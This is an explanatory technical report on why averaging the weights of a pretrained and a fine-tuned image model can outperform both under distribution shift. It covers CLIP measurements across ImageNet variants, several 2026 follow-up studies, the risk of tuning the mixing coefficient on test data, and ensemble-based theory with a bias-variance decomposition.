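# Why weight averages can beat both endpoints under distribution shift

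## The result to be explained

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one. A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same places, so one can average them position by position and load the results into a third network, no larger or slower than the originals. The practice, also known as model merging, has become common. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reports that merged models make up roughly 30% of the language models on a public leaderboard run by the software platform Hugging Face.

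When a copy of a broadly trained model is trained further on a single task, the copy does better on data like those used in the further training, while the original often holds up better when the data change. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) found that averaging the two models' weights could give a model that beat both on changed data, although one would expect its performance to fall between theirs.

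### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

Their main example is CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data before anyone has chosen a particular task. The OpenAI team collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs, increasing the similarity between the vectors of the N true pairs and decreasing it for the N² − N false pairings. With their batch of 32,768 pairs, that makes over a billion false pairings per step.

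The trained model can serve as a classifier even though this procedure uses no fixed list of categories. To sort photographs into lemons, buses and so on, one writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a lemon"), runs the captions through the text network, and compares the vector of a new photograph with each caption's vector. The category with the highest score is the prediction. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on labelled examples of the task. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP did this without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs on which ResNet-50 was trained.

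The model's raw scores, one per category, are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if two categories have logits of 3 and 1, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. In CLIP, the logits are the similarities multiplied by a scale factor learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled data for a particular task. Wortsman and colleagues first treated the caption vectors as the network's last layer, which made zero-shot CLIP an ordinary classifier with weights θ0. They then trained it further on ImageNet's labelled photographs to get new weights, θ1. They used both end-to-end fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and a variant that takes less compute and changes only the last layer. Below, the zero-shot model is the network with weights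 θ0 and the fine-tuned model is the network with weights θ1.

### Reference data and shifted data

The reference distribution is the data used for fine-tuning, here ImageNet. A shifted distribution has the same task but a different kind of data. The main experiments use five shifted distributions, all with categories that ImageNet also contains.

| Test set | What the pictures are |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected to reproduce ImageNet's test set closely |
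| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, for 200 categories |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, with 113 categories that overlap ImageNet's |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, for 200 categories |

All five are natural shifts, meaning nobody digitally altered the pictures to make them harder, as other tests do by changing contrast or brightness. ImageNet-A is still unusual because its compilers chose pictures that one particular network misclassified.

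Shifts also differ in what changes. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. In a diversity shift, the distribution of inputs, p(X), changes, but the right answer Y for each input stays the same. A driver who learned in summer faces a diversity shift on their first snowy road, where the scenery is unfamiliar but a stop sign still means stop. In a correlation shift, the relation between inputs and right answers, p(Y|X), changes. The same driver would face a correlation shift after moving from a country where flashed headlights mean "after you" to one where they mean "get out of the way".

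A feature is a property of an input that a model can use. An invariant feature predicts the right answer under every distribution under consideration, while a spurious feature predicts it in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In ColoredMNIST, a test of coloured handwritten digits that Ramé and colleagues use, the link between colour and label in the training data is reversed in the test data. The shape of a digit is the invariant feature and its colour is the spurious one.

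By these definitions, the five ImageNet variants are mainly diversity shifts, because the correct label for a sketch of a lemon is still "lemon". Spurious features can fail under both kinds of shift. Under a diversity shift, for example, yellow helps identify lemons in photographs but not in pencil drawings, even though the labels haven't changed.

### The path and the two claims

For any number α between 0 and 1, one can build a network with the weights

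(1−α)θ0 + αθ1.

The mixing coefficient α is the share of the fine-tuned weights in the mixture. The mixture is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1; at α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. The path is the set of all mixtures from α = 0 to α = 1, and computing another point on it takes no further training. The path requires a pretrained model that can already perform the task, as CLIP can. Many pretrained networks have no output layer for the new task, so they cannot be scored at α = 0.

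Write Acc(α) for the accuracy of the mixture on some test set. Wortsman and colleagues made two observations about it, which later discussion tends to run together. The weaker one is that for every α on the path

Acc(α) ≥ (1−α)·Acc(0) + α·Acc(1).

The right-hand side is the straight line between the accuracies of the two endpoints. We can reach that line without averaging weights by using the fine-tuned model on each image with probability α and the zero-shot model otherwise. A weight average below the line would be less accurate than this random choice.

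The strong claim is that for some α

Acc(α) > max{Acc(0), Acc(1)},

so that the mixture beats the better of the two models. (Wortsman and colleagues write ≥ here, but the better endpoint meets that condition by itself, so the claim has content only with the strict sign.)

Suppose the zero-shot model scores 60% on a shifted test set, the fine-tuned model 70%, and the half-and-half mixture 68%. The straight line between the endpoints is at 65% when α = 0.5, so the mixture is three points above it and the weak claim holds there. But the mixture is also two points below the fine-tuned model, so someone who wanted the best accuracy would use the fine-tuned model. If accuracy stays above the line along the whole path but never exceeds 70%, the weak claim is true throughout and the strong claim is false. If the mixture scored 72% instead, both claims would hold at that point. The strong claim implies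 the weak one, because a mixture that beats both endpoints also beats any weighted average of their accuracies, but the weak claim does not imply the strong one.

The difference between the two claims grows with the accuracy gap between the endpoints. When the endpoints are equally accurate, the line is flat, and any mixture above it beats both. When one is far more accurate, a mixture can be well above the line and still fall short of the better endpoint. If the zero-shot model is the better endpoint, as it often is under distribution shift, a report that the mixture "improves on the fine-tuned model" does not establish the strong claim.

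Both situations occur in real measurements. For a large CLIP model, the half-and-half mixture averaged 76.9% over the five variants, against 73.3% for the zero-shot model and 68.6% for the fine-tuned one. For BASIC-L, another model pretrained on images and text, the half-and-half mixture scored 83.4%, well above the line but below the zero-shot model's 84.1%. A different α took BASIC-L to 85.0%, but Wortsman and colleagues chose that α by its score on the test sets themselves. The strong claim is only that a good α exists. Finding it without labelled examples of the shifted data is a separate problem, and they advise anyone with no knowledge of the domain to use 0.5.

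### Why averaging should not work

Averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their outputs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Each layer's weights multiply the results of the layer before it, with a nonlinear function in between.

A toy network shows how badly weight averaging can fail. It has two inputs and two hidden units, each of which outputs the value it receives if that is positive and zero otherwise. In network A, unit 1 receives the first input, unit 2 receives the second, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so unit 1 receives the second input, unit 2 receives the first, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. The two networks give the same output for every input. In their average, each unit receives half of each input, and the output weight on each unit is the mean of +1 and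 −1, which is zero. The averaged network therefore outputs zero for every input.

Training from random weights does not determine which unit takes which role. Crisostomi calculates that a network with hidden layers of widths d1 to dL has d1! × … × dL! arrangements of its units that compute exactly the same function. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800. Two networks trained from independent random weights will generally end up with different arrangements, and averaging their weights destroys what each has learned.

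Even two networks trained from the same random start can have high error between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of one randomly initialised network on the same images, varying only the order of the images and the random alterations applied to them, and measured the error along the straight line between the trained copies. The error barely rose for a small network on handwritten digits, but it reached the level of random guessing for the larger image classifiers. The rise disappeared when the copies split only after sharing the first 3% of training for a small network on small images, or the first 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

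A shared pretrained start normally avoids the problem. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no hump between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear humps between networks trained from random ones. There are exceptions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports language tasks where networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model ended up in a few separate regions, and *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of pretrained networks varies greatly between tasks.

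The absence of a hump explains why the mixture is not ruined, and perhaps why it stays near the straight line, but not why it does better than either endpoint. This case is also less familiar than the one Neyshabur and colleagues examined, where both networks had been fine-tuned on the same task. Here one endpoint is the pretrained model, which has never been trained on the task's labels.

### Averaging outputs, and four explanations

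There is an older way to combine models, the output ensemble, in which one runs each network separately and averages what they put out. People do the same with two weather services: if one gives a 20% chance of rain and the other 60%, they plan for 40%. For two networks f(x, θ0) and f(x, θ1) with input x, the output ensemble is

(1−α)·f(x, θ0) + α·f(x, θ1).

It needs two full computations for every input, where a weight average needs one.

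Averaging the weights and ensembling the outputs give exactly the same result if fine-tuning has changed only the last layer. Both models then compute the same image vector g(x), and their logits are g(x) times the last-layer weights W0 or W1. Multiplying g(x) by (1−α)W0 + αW1 gives (1−α)·g(x)W0 + α·g(x)W1, which is the output ensemble of the logits. If the earlier layers change too, this equality fails, and theory and measurement are needed to tell whether it still holds approximately.

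Researchers have proposed four explanations of the strong claim, and more than one could be true. On the ensemble account, a weight average behaves roughly like an output ensemble if the weights are close enough together (a condition called locality), and it does better because the two models make different mistakes. On the feature account, averaging spreads a model's reliance over many spurious features, so a shift that breaks any one of them does less damage. On the shrinkage account, averaging pulls the weights back toward θ0, undoing the part of fine-tuning that went too far, much as a training penalty on distance from θ0 would. On the flatness account, the two endpoints lie toward the edges of a broad region of low loss (the quantity that training minimises), and the average lies nearer its centre, where a change in the data does less harm.

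## Accuracy measured along the path between the two models

All four explanations have to fit the curves of accuracy against the mixing coefficient α, on the reference distribution and on each shifted one. For CLIP and ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues built 21 networks along the path, raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and measured each one's accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs and on the five shifted sets.

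The table shows part of their sweep for ViT-L/14@336, a large CLIP model that takes 336×336-pixel images. Fine-tuning changed all of its weights. The third column is the plain average of the scores on the five shifted sets, and the columns after it give those scores separately. Bold marks each column's highest score in the full sweep.

| α | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
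|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| 0.10 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 79.8 |
| 0.20 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 | **90.3** | 64.3 | 71.6 | 80.8 |
| 0.30 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 78.3 | **90.3** | 64.9 | **72.1** | **81.0** |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | **77.4** | 78.7 | 90.1 | **65.0** | 72.0 | **81.0** |
| 0.50 | 86.8 | 76.9 | **79.5** | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |
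| 0.60 | **87.1** | 76.0 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 64.1 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| 0.70 | **87.1** | 74.9 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 76.5 |
| 0.80 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 61.7 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |

On the shifted sets, average accuracy rises from 73.3% for the zero-shot model to 77.4% at α = 0.35. It falls back to the zero-shot level only at α = 0.80, even though the fine-tuned model is 4.7 points worse than the zero-shot one. On ImageNet, the best mixtures score 87.1%, against 86.2% for the fine-tuned model. Every α from 0.45 to 0.75 gives a network that beats both endpoints on both ImageNet and the shift average, so for this model the result doesn't require a precise choice of α.

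The curves rise steeply near the ends and are flat near their peaks. Moving 5% of the way from the zero-shot weights to the fine-tuned ones adds 2.1 points on ImageNet and 1.3 on the shifts. Moving 5% of the way back from the fine-tuned weights also adds 1.3 on the shifts. Between α = 0.25 and α = 0.50, the shift average stays within half a point of its maximum.

### Where the peak falls

The best α differs between test sets and depends on which endpoint is better there. The next table lists the accuracy gap between the endpoints, the best α, and the gain over the better endpoint. It covers the large model and ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model in which Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights. A range of α means that several mixtures tied.

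| Test set | Large model: fine-tuned minus zero-shot | Peak α | Gain over better endpoint | Small model: fine-tuned minus zero-shot | Peak α | Gain over better endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.6 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.9 | +13.0 | 0.65–0.75 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +6.3 | 0.50 | 2.7 | +9.0 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | −3.0 | 0.35–0.40 | 4.1 | −1.9 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| ObjectNet | −5.2 | 0.25–0.30 | 3.6 | −3.4 | 0.40 | 4.7 |
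| ImageNet-R | −9.2 | 0.20–0.30 | 1.3 | −12.0 | 0.20–0.30 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −12.2 | 0.25–0.35 | 3.4 | −13.1 | 0.25–0.30 | 4.8 |

The peak is at or beyond the halfway point on shifts where fine-tuning helps, and nearer the zero-shot model on shifts where it hurts. Averaging over the five shifts gives a peak nearer the zero-shot model, at 0.35 for the large model and 0.40 for the small one, because fine-tuning hurts on four of the five. The exception is ImageNet-V2, which makes sense because its compilers tried to copy ImageNet's own test set.

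But the accuracy gap doesn't fully explain where the peak falls. On Sketch, the endpoints are within three points of each other, but the peak is at about 0.4 rather than 0.5. For the large model on ImageNet-V2, the fine-tuned endpoint is 6.3 points ahead, but the peak is still only at the halfway mark. Something besides accuracy shifts the best mixture toward the zero-shot weights, and the theory of two unequal models, below, offers a possible explanation.

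Gains are generally largest where the endpoints have similar accuracy, as on Sketch. ImageNet-A is an exception. The small model gets 49.8% zero-shot and 36.7% after fine-tuning, but a mixture of the two sets of weights reaches 54.6%. An explanation based only on the two models' accuracies would predict a small gain here.

### When only the last layer changes

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the sweep after fine-tuning only the last layer. The mixture is then exactly an output ensemble, so these runs measure the effect of ensembling without any contribution from the geometry of the loss. The scores are averages over the five shifted sets.

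| Model and layers changed | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, all layers | 73.3 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 77.4 (at 0.35) |
| Large, last layer | 73.4 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 75.9 (at 0.50) |
| Small, all layers | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 63.5 (at 0.40) |
| Small, last layer | 58.4 | 57.2 | 61.0 | 61.1 (at 0.35) |

The strong claim holds in all four rows, so ensembling alone is enough to produce the effect. For the large model, ensembling alone adds 2.5 points on shifted data. The runs that changed every layer gained more, 4.1 points, and produced a better average even though their fine-tuned endpoint was four points worse under shift. The small model shows the same pattern. The fully fine-tuned network may differ more from the zero-shot one in its mistakes, which would make it more useful in an ensemble, or averaging the earlier layers may do something that an output ensemble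 cannot. These accuracy figures don't separate the two explanations.

On ImageNet itself, the last-layer runs hardly support the strong claim. The large model's best mixture scores 85.3%, compared with 85.2% for its fine-tuned endpoint, and the small model's best mixture scores 80.0%, compared with 79.9%. At α = 0.5, the mixture scores below the fine-tuned endpoint by 1.5 points for the large model and 1.7 points for the small one.

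### Other pretrained models and other shifts

The pattern is not limited to CLIP, although the evidence for other models is thinner. For BASIC-L, an equal mixture of the two models beat the fine-tuned model by over 7 points on the shift average and by 0.4 points on ImageNet, but it did worse than the zero-shot model under shift. Wortsman and colleagues report similar trends for ALIGN, which resembles CLIP but was trained on different images and text.

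The most informative additional test used a model pretrained without captions on JFT-300M, a large collection of images sorted into categories. The researchers made it a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by matching JFT's categories to ImageNet's by hand. Some mixtures of its zero-shot and fine-tuned weights beat both endpoints on the shifted sets. At α = 0.8, the mixture was 2.2 points better than the fine-tuned model on those sets and within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet. So the effect doesn't require training on image-text pairs.

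They also tried six shifts unrelated to the ImageNet variants, fixing α at 0.5:

- Two come from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice. One has satellite images from different regions and the other has wildlife photographs from different places.
- Two are re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.
- Two consist of frames from videos.

Under distribution shift, the mixture beat the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife, 1.7 and 2.1 on the CIFAR-10 sets, and 9.0 and 23.2 on the video sets. On reference data, it lost at most 0.3 points.

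The WILDS results are the strongest evidence that an average can beat both endpoints. The zero-shot model scores under 30% on both shifts, so the fine-tuned model is almost certainly the better endpoint, and the midpoint between the two is more accurate still. The 23-point video gain is weaker evidence because it is measured only against the fine-tuned model, and much of it could be accuracy that fine-tuning had destroyed and averaging restored.

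How much fine-tuning destroys depends on how it is done. Wortsman and colleagues trained a small CLIP model for ten passes through the data with two different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. A study that fine-tunes aggressively will therefore report a large gain over the fine-tuned model almost regardless of why averaging works. Comparing the mixture with the better endpoint avoids this. (Early stopping and penalties on distance from θ0 also limit the damage, and the section on shrinkage compares them with averaging.)

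Averaging also helps when there is no shift. On each of seven datasets whose training and test images came from the same source, the half-and-half average was more accurate than the standard fine-tuned model. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.6% on a set of texture photographs, and from 98.6% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10, which roughly halves the errors there. Averaging must therefore do more than make a model robust to changed data.

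### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies have taken the method to tasks that differ more from the pretrained model's original abilities, and the results are more mixed.

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and tested it on 348 bird classes from another collection, none of them in CUB-200. This is a harder shift than testing on a sketch of a lemon, because the correct answers are also new. In one test, the model matches photographs to bird names. In the other, it matches them to descriptions of visible features, such as the colour of the crown and underparts. The researchers ran both tests on a model fine-tuned on captions with only names and on one whose captions also listed features. The scores below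 are percentages correct on the unfamiliar birds.

| α | Naming (trained on names) | Naming (trained on names and features) | Matching descriptions (trained on names) | Matching descriptions (trained on names and features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.93 | 83.03 | 13.85 | 13.87 |
| 0.25 | 83.60 | 83.25 | 14.60 | 15.57 |
| 0.50 | 82.25 | 82.03 | 15.06 | 17.00 |
| 0.75 | 78.06 | 79.97 | 15.00 | 16.95 |
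| 1 | 71.55 | 76.00 | 13.74 | 15.14 |

Some mixture beats both endpoints in every column, and the same is true of the four corresponding tests on CUB-200's own birds. For naming unfamiliar birds, only α = 0.25 beats both endpoints, by 0.67 points in one case and 0.22 in the other. The equal mixture is worse than the pretrained model. The 0.22 gain is not far above the 0.10 difference between the pretrained model's scores in the two naming columns, which should be identical because fine-tuning doesn't affect them. Matching descriptions gives clearer gains, up to 1.86 points on unfamiliar birds and 5.9 on CUB-200. Onda and colleagues used one model, one training run per condition and five values of α, and they present the sweep as a check on whether the losses from fine-tuning are reversible.

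In *Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), averaging raised one score only by lowering another. The paper studies object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture and name them. After fine-tuning on 185 images with 22 categories, a detector improves on those categories but puts boxes on fewer objects of other kinds. The paper measures this loss with held-out coverage, which is the share of objects outside the new task's categories that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes overlaps closely enough. Its mixing coefficient is the pretrained model's share, so the numbers here are converted to this report's α.

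At α = 0.75, coverage rose above the fine-tuned detector's level in all six combinations of three architectures and two tasks. Mean average precision on the new task, the usual accuracy score for detectors, fell by at most 2.47 points, and by less than one point in four of the six combinations. The mixture recovered part of the coverage lost in fine-tuning but did not beat the better model on either score. Moving further toward the pretrained model sharply reduced accuracy on the new task. For one detector, average precision fell from 79.98 at α = 0.75 to 66.61 at α = 0.5 and 24.18 at α = 0.25. The midpoint that works well for CLIP doesn't work in this setting, where the pretrained network can barely do the new task and the layer that names objects has to come from the fine-tuned model because its size changed.

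Bui and colleagues also found that part of the benefit came from averaging the statistics stored in batch normalisation layers. Many networks contain these layers, which rescale the values passing through them using a stored mean and variance. The network collects these statistics from its training data, and gradient descent doesn't adjust them. In the YOLOX detector, Bui and colleagues compared mixing everything with mixing only the trained weights. Across five training runs, the stored statistics accounted for about 35% of the recovered coverage on one task and 54–56% on the other.

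The useful change in the statistics was back toward the pretraining data. Recomputing them on images from the new task recovered about a third of their contribution on one task and made results worse on the other. CLIP's vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation, with no stored running statistics, so this can't account for the ImageNet curves above. But half of an effect measured in an older convolutional detector may come from these statistics, which none of the four explanations mentions.

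In the third study, *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, Xue and Xu (2026) fine-tuned an image-text model to find clothing from a written query, adding a training term that kept its image vectors close to the pretrained model's. They then mixed the fine-tuned model's weights with the pretrained model's. On Fashion200k, a collection from outside their training catalogue, the pretrained model found 26.1% of the relevant items in its first ten results and the mixture found 28.6%. The paper lists a fully fine-tuned model with the same extra training term at 24.8%. If that is the model they mixed, the mixture beat both endpoints here and on every other benchmark and measure they report. The size of the gain depends on how they chose α.

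### Choosing α after seeing the answers

Xue and Xu tried ten values of α on the same benchmarks they report, and kept the one that maximised the smallest margin over two baseline models. They argue that choosing a single number leaves little room for overfitting. This argument is fair for the 2.5-point gain over the pretrained model on Fashion200k. It is weaker for the 0.3-point lead over the best competing fashion model on the same benchmark, because they chose α to improve margins over the competition.

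Picking the best α on the test set overstates the gain, partly because of chance. Suppose five mixtures all have a true accuracy of 77%, and the test set has 10,000 images. Each measured score then has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 10,000), or about 0.4 points. If the errors in the five scores were independent, the highest score would average about 77.5%. In practice, neighbouring mixtures agree on most images, so the errors in their scores are correlated and the overstatement is smaller.

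The larger distortion comes from choosing α with labelled examples of the shifted data, which someone deploying a model doesn't usually have. Wortsman and colleagues' main table lists an "optimal α" row for the large CLIP model with 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the shifts. They picked α separately for each column, so no single network achieves both. The network with 77.4% on the shifts gets 85.7% on ImageNet, half a point below plain fine-tuning.

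A practitioner who has only reference data could choose the α with the highest reference accuracy. For the large model with every layer fine-tuned, ImageNet accuracy is highest at α = 0.60 to 0.70, where accuracy on the shifts is 76.0% to 74.9%. That is below the 77.4% peak but above both endpoints. This method works less well for the last-layer runs. For the small model, ImageNet accuracy is highest at α = 0.90, where the shift average is 58.3%, slightly below the zero-shot model's 58.4%, so choosing α this way misses all of the gain available from averaging.

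Fixing α at 0.5 avoids having to choose a value and loses little accuracy on these tests. Across the four CLIP runs, the best α beats 0.5 by 0 to 0.5 points on the shift average. The loss on a single test set can be larger, up to 2.4 points for the small model on ImageNet-A. With every layer fine-tuned, the equal mixture beats both endpoints on all six test sets for both models. With only the last layer fine-tuned, it does so in 9 of 12 comparisons. These counts are the fairest summary of the strong claim for CLIP because nobody tuned α separately for each test, although Wortsman and colleagues recommended 0.5 after seeing how well it worked.

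For the detectors, where 0.5 is a poor choice, Bui and colleagues tested whether a good α transfers to a new combination of architecture and task. They used five of their six combinations to find the α that recovered the most coverage for an average loss of one point of precision, then applied it to the sixth. They repeated this with each combination left out in turn, and α was always between 0.73 and 0.75. Coverage on the left-out combination always improved, and the gain was within 0.25 points of the best possible if α had been chosen on that combination with the same allowed loss. The chosen α ranged from about 0.85 when the allowed loss was a quarter of a point to 0.64 when it was five points.

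## Theory: weight averaging as an approximate ensemble

When fine-tuning changes every layer, the ensemble account depends on having a reason to think the weight average still behaves like an ensemble and a reason why ensembling should help on shifted data. Ramé and colleagues worked out both for a method they call Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA). They fine-tune one pretrained network M separate times with different settings (learning rate, dropout, order of the images) and average the weights of the M resulting models equally. The zero-shot model is not one of the M, which limits how far their theorem applies to the CLIP experiments.

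### Why the first-order terms cancel

Call the weights of the M fine-tuned networks w1 to wM and their average w̄. Near w̄, a Taylor expansion gives the output of network m as

f(x, wm) = f(x, w̄) + ∇f(x, w̄)·(wm − w̄) + remainder.

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes, and the remainder shrinks with the square of the distance between wm and w̄. Now average this equation over the M networks. The left side becomes the output ensemble. On the right, f(x, w̄) is the weight average's output and is the same for every m. The middle terms add up to zero, because the deviations of any set of numbers from their own mean add up to zero. That leaves

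output ensemble − weight average = O(Δ²),

where Δ is the distance from w̄ to the farthest of the M networks, and O(Δ²) means "at most some constant times Δ², when Δ is small". The same bound holds for the loss, because a small change in output causes a proportionally small change in loss.

A network with two weights in a row, whose output is a·b·x, shows the size of the gap between the ensemble and the weight average. At x = 1, a model with a = b = 1.1 outputs 1.21 and one with a = b = 0.9 outputs 0.81, so their ensemble outputs 1.01. The weight average has a = b = 1 and outputs 1.00. If the models are twice as far apart, at 1.2 and 0.8, the ensemble outputs 1.04 and the weight average still outputs 1.00. Doubling the distance quadrupled the gap, from 0.01 to 0.04.

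The constant in front of Δ² depends on how sharply the output curves between the networks, so the same distance can give a small approximation error in one network and a large one in another. The lemma therefore sets no absolute threshold for "close". It also doesn't show whether the averaged network or the ensemble is better.

In practice, weight averages and output ensembles can be about equally accurate. Ramé and colleagues compared them on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections in which the test pictures come from a source or style missing from the training data. When the last layer started from random weights, output ensembles with M = 20 averaged 67.1% accuracy, weight averages 66.8%, and the best single run, chosen on validation data, 64.6%. When every run started from a last layer trained beforehand, the figures were 67.2%, 67.6% and 65.6%. The weight average therefore got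 about the same benefit as the ensemble with a twentieth of the compute per image.

### Splitting the expected error

Two training runs on the same task give different networks, so Ramé and colleagues study the error one should expect over all the runs that could have happened. They use squared error, (right answer − prediction)², and split it into four parts:

- Bias is the right answer minus the mean prediction over all possible runs. It is the part of the error that the runs have in common.
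- Variance is the mean squared deviation of one run's prediction from that mean prediction.
- Covariance is the mean product of two runs' deviations on the same input. It is high when runs tend to stray in the same direction together.
- The locality term is the error from replacing the output ensemble with the weight average. It is of the order of the expected value of Δ².

The result, averaged over the test inputs, is

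expected error = bias² + variance/M + ((M−1)/M)·covariance + locality term.

The middle terms come from the formula for the variance of an average, which gives a weight of 1/M² to each of the M networks' variances and to each of the M(M−1) covariances between ordered pairs of different networks. Ueda and Nakano published this decomposition for output ensembles in 1996, and Ramé and colleagues used the lemma to extend it to weight averages.

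Suppose bias² is 0.04, variance is 0.09, covariance is 0.03, and the networks are close enough to ignore the locality term.

| Networks averaged | Bias² | Variance part | Covariance part | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.0045 | 0.0285 | 0.073 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Adding a second network achieves half of the possible improvement. Adding more than 20 gains almost nothing further, because averaging removes neither the bias nor the covariance. If all the runs made identical predictions, covariance would equal variance and the error would stay at 0.13 regardless of the number of networks.

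Covariance can never exceed variance, so, apart from the locality term, the expected error of the weight average is never higher than that of one member. This compares the average with a typical member, but the strong claim is about the best one. If the runs are about equally good and their deviations vary from image to image, every member scores close to 0.13 on a large test set, and a two-network average beats both members. If some runs are consistently bad, the best member can beat the average. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs in DomainBed, bad runs lowered the average's accuracy, but it still beat the single run chosen on validation data. With last layers that started from random weights, averaging all 20 runs gave 48.9%, against 48.3% for the chosen run. Adding a run only if validation accuracy did not fall gave 50.5%.

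### Which shift raises which term

For the bias, write f_S(x) for the right answer to input x under the training distribution and f_T(x) for the right answer under the test distribution. Ramé and colleagues assume that the mean prediction is nearly perfect on the training distribution. The squared bias on the test distribution is then approximately the sum of two terms:

- Correlation shift: the average of (f_T(x) − f_S(x))² over test inputs that can also occur in training.
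- Support mismatch: the average of (f_T(x) − mean prediction)² over test inputs that never occur in training.

Each average counts inputs as often as they occur in the test data, and the other inputs contribute zero.

Suppose labels are 0 or 1, and a shift reverses the correct label for 20% of test inputs, all of a kind seen in training. The correlation-shift term is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2 for one network or a thousand, because every run has learned the same outdated rule. The theory therefore predicts that averaging will not help under correlation shift, and Ramé and colleagues found that it did not help on ColoredMNIST.

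Support mismatch complicates the simple theory that averaging handles diversity shifts and fails on correlation shifts. Going from photographs to sketches is a diversity shift, but a training set of photographs contains few inputs like the sketches, so some of the error on sketches is bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. Ramé and colleagues cite a proof that no method can remove this bias in general, since the training data don't constrain the labels of inputs that never occur in them. They suggest working with features instead of pixels. If pretraining has taught the network to give a drawn lemon and a photographed lemon similar vectors, the sketch is no longer outside the training data in feature space. On this view, averaging needs a good pretrained model to work well under diversity shift.

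The variance result needs the kernel regime. As *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) explains, a sufficiently wide network trained with small steps behaves almost like its own first-order expansion around its starting weights. Its training then depends on a kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

with the gradients taken at the starting weights. The kernel measures how far a training step on x′ moves the prediction for x. Ramé and colleagues treat the trained networks as draws from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose variance at input x is

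var(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·K(X, x),

where X stands for all the training inputs. K(x, x) is the variance before training, and the rest is the variance that the training inputs remove.

They simplify this by assuming that K(x, x) has the same value λ for every training input and that K is close to zero between different training inputs. The matrix K(X, X) is then almost diagonal, and

var(x) ≈ K(x, x) − (1/λ)·ΣK(x, x_S)²,

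with the sum running over the training inputs x_S. For example, let λ and K(x, x) both be 1. A test photograph with similarity 0.9 to one training photograph and zero to the others has a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A drawing whose only similarity is 0.3 has a variance of 0.91.

The last step rewrites the average variance using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of data. Its square is the average similarity within one set, plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them. With K² as the similarity and n training inputs,

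average variance ≈ (n/2λ)·MMD² + terms that involve no comparison with the training inputs.

More training data lower the variance, despite the n in front, because one of the remaining terms is negative and also grows with n. For a fixed test set, variance rises as the training inputs move away from the test inputs. Averaging M networks divides the variance by M, so it removes the most error where the variance is largest.

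### What the assumptions cost

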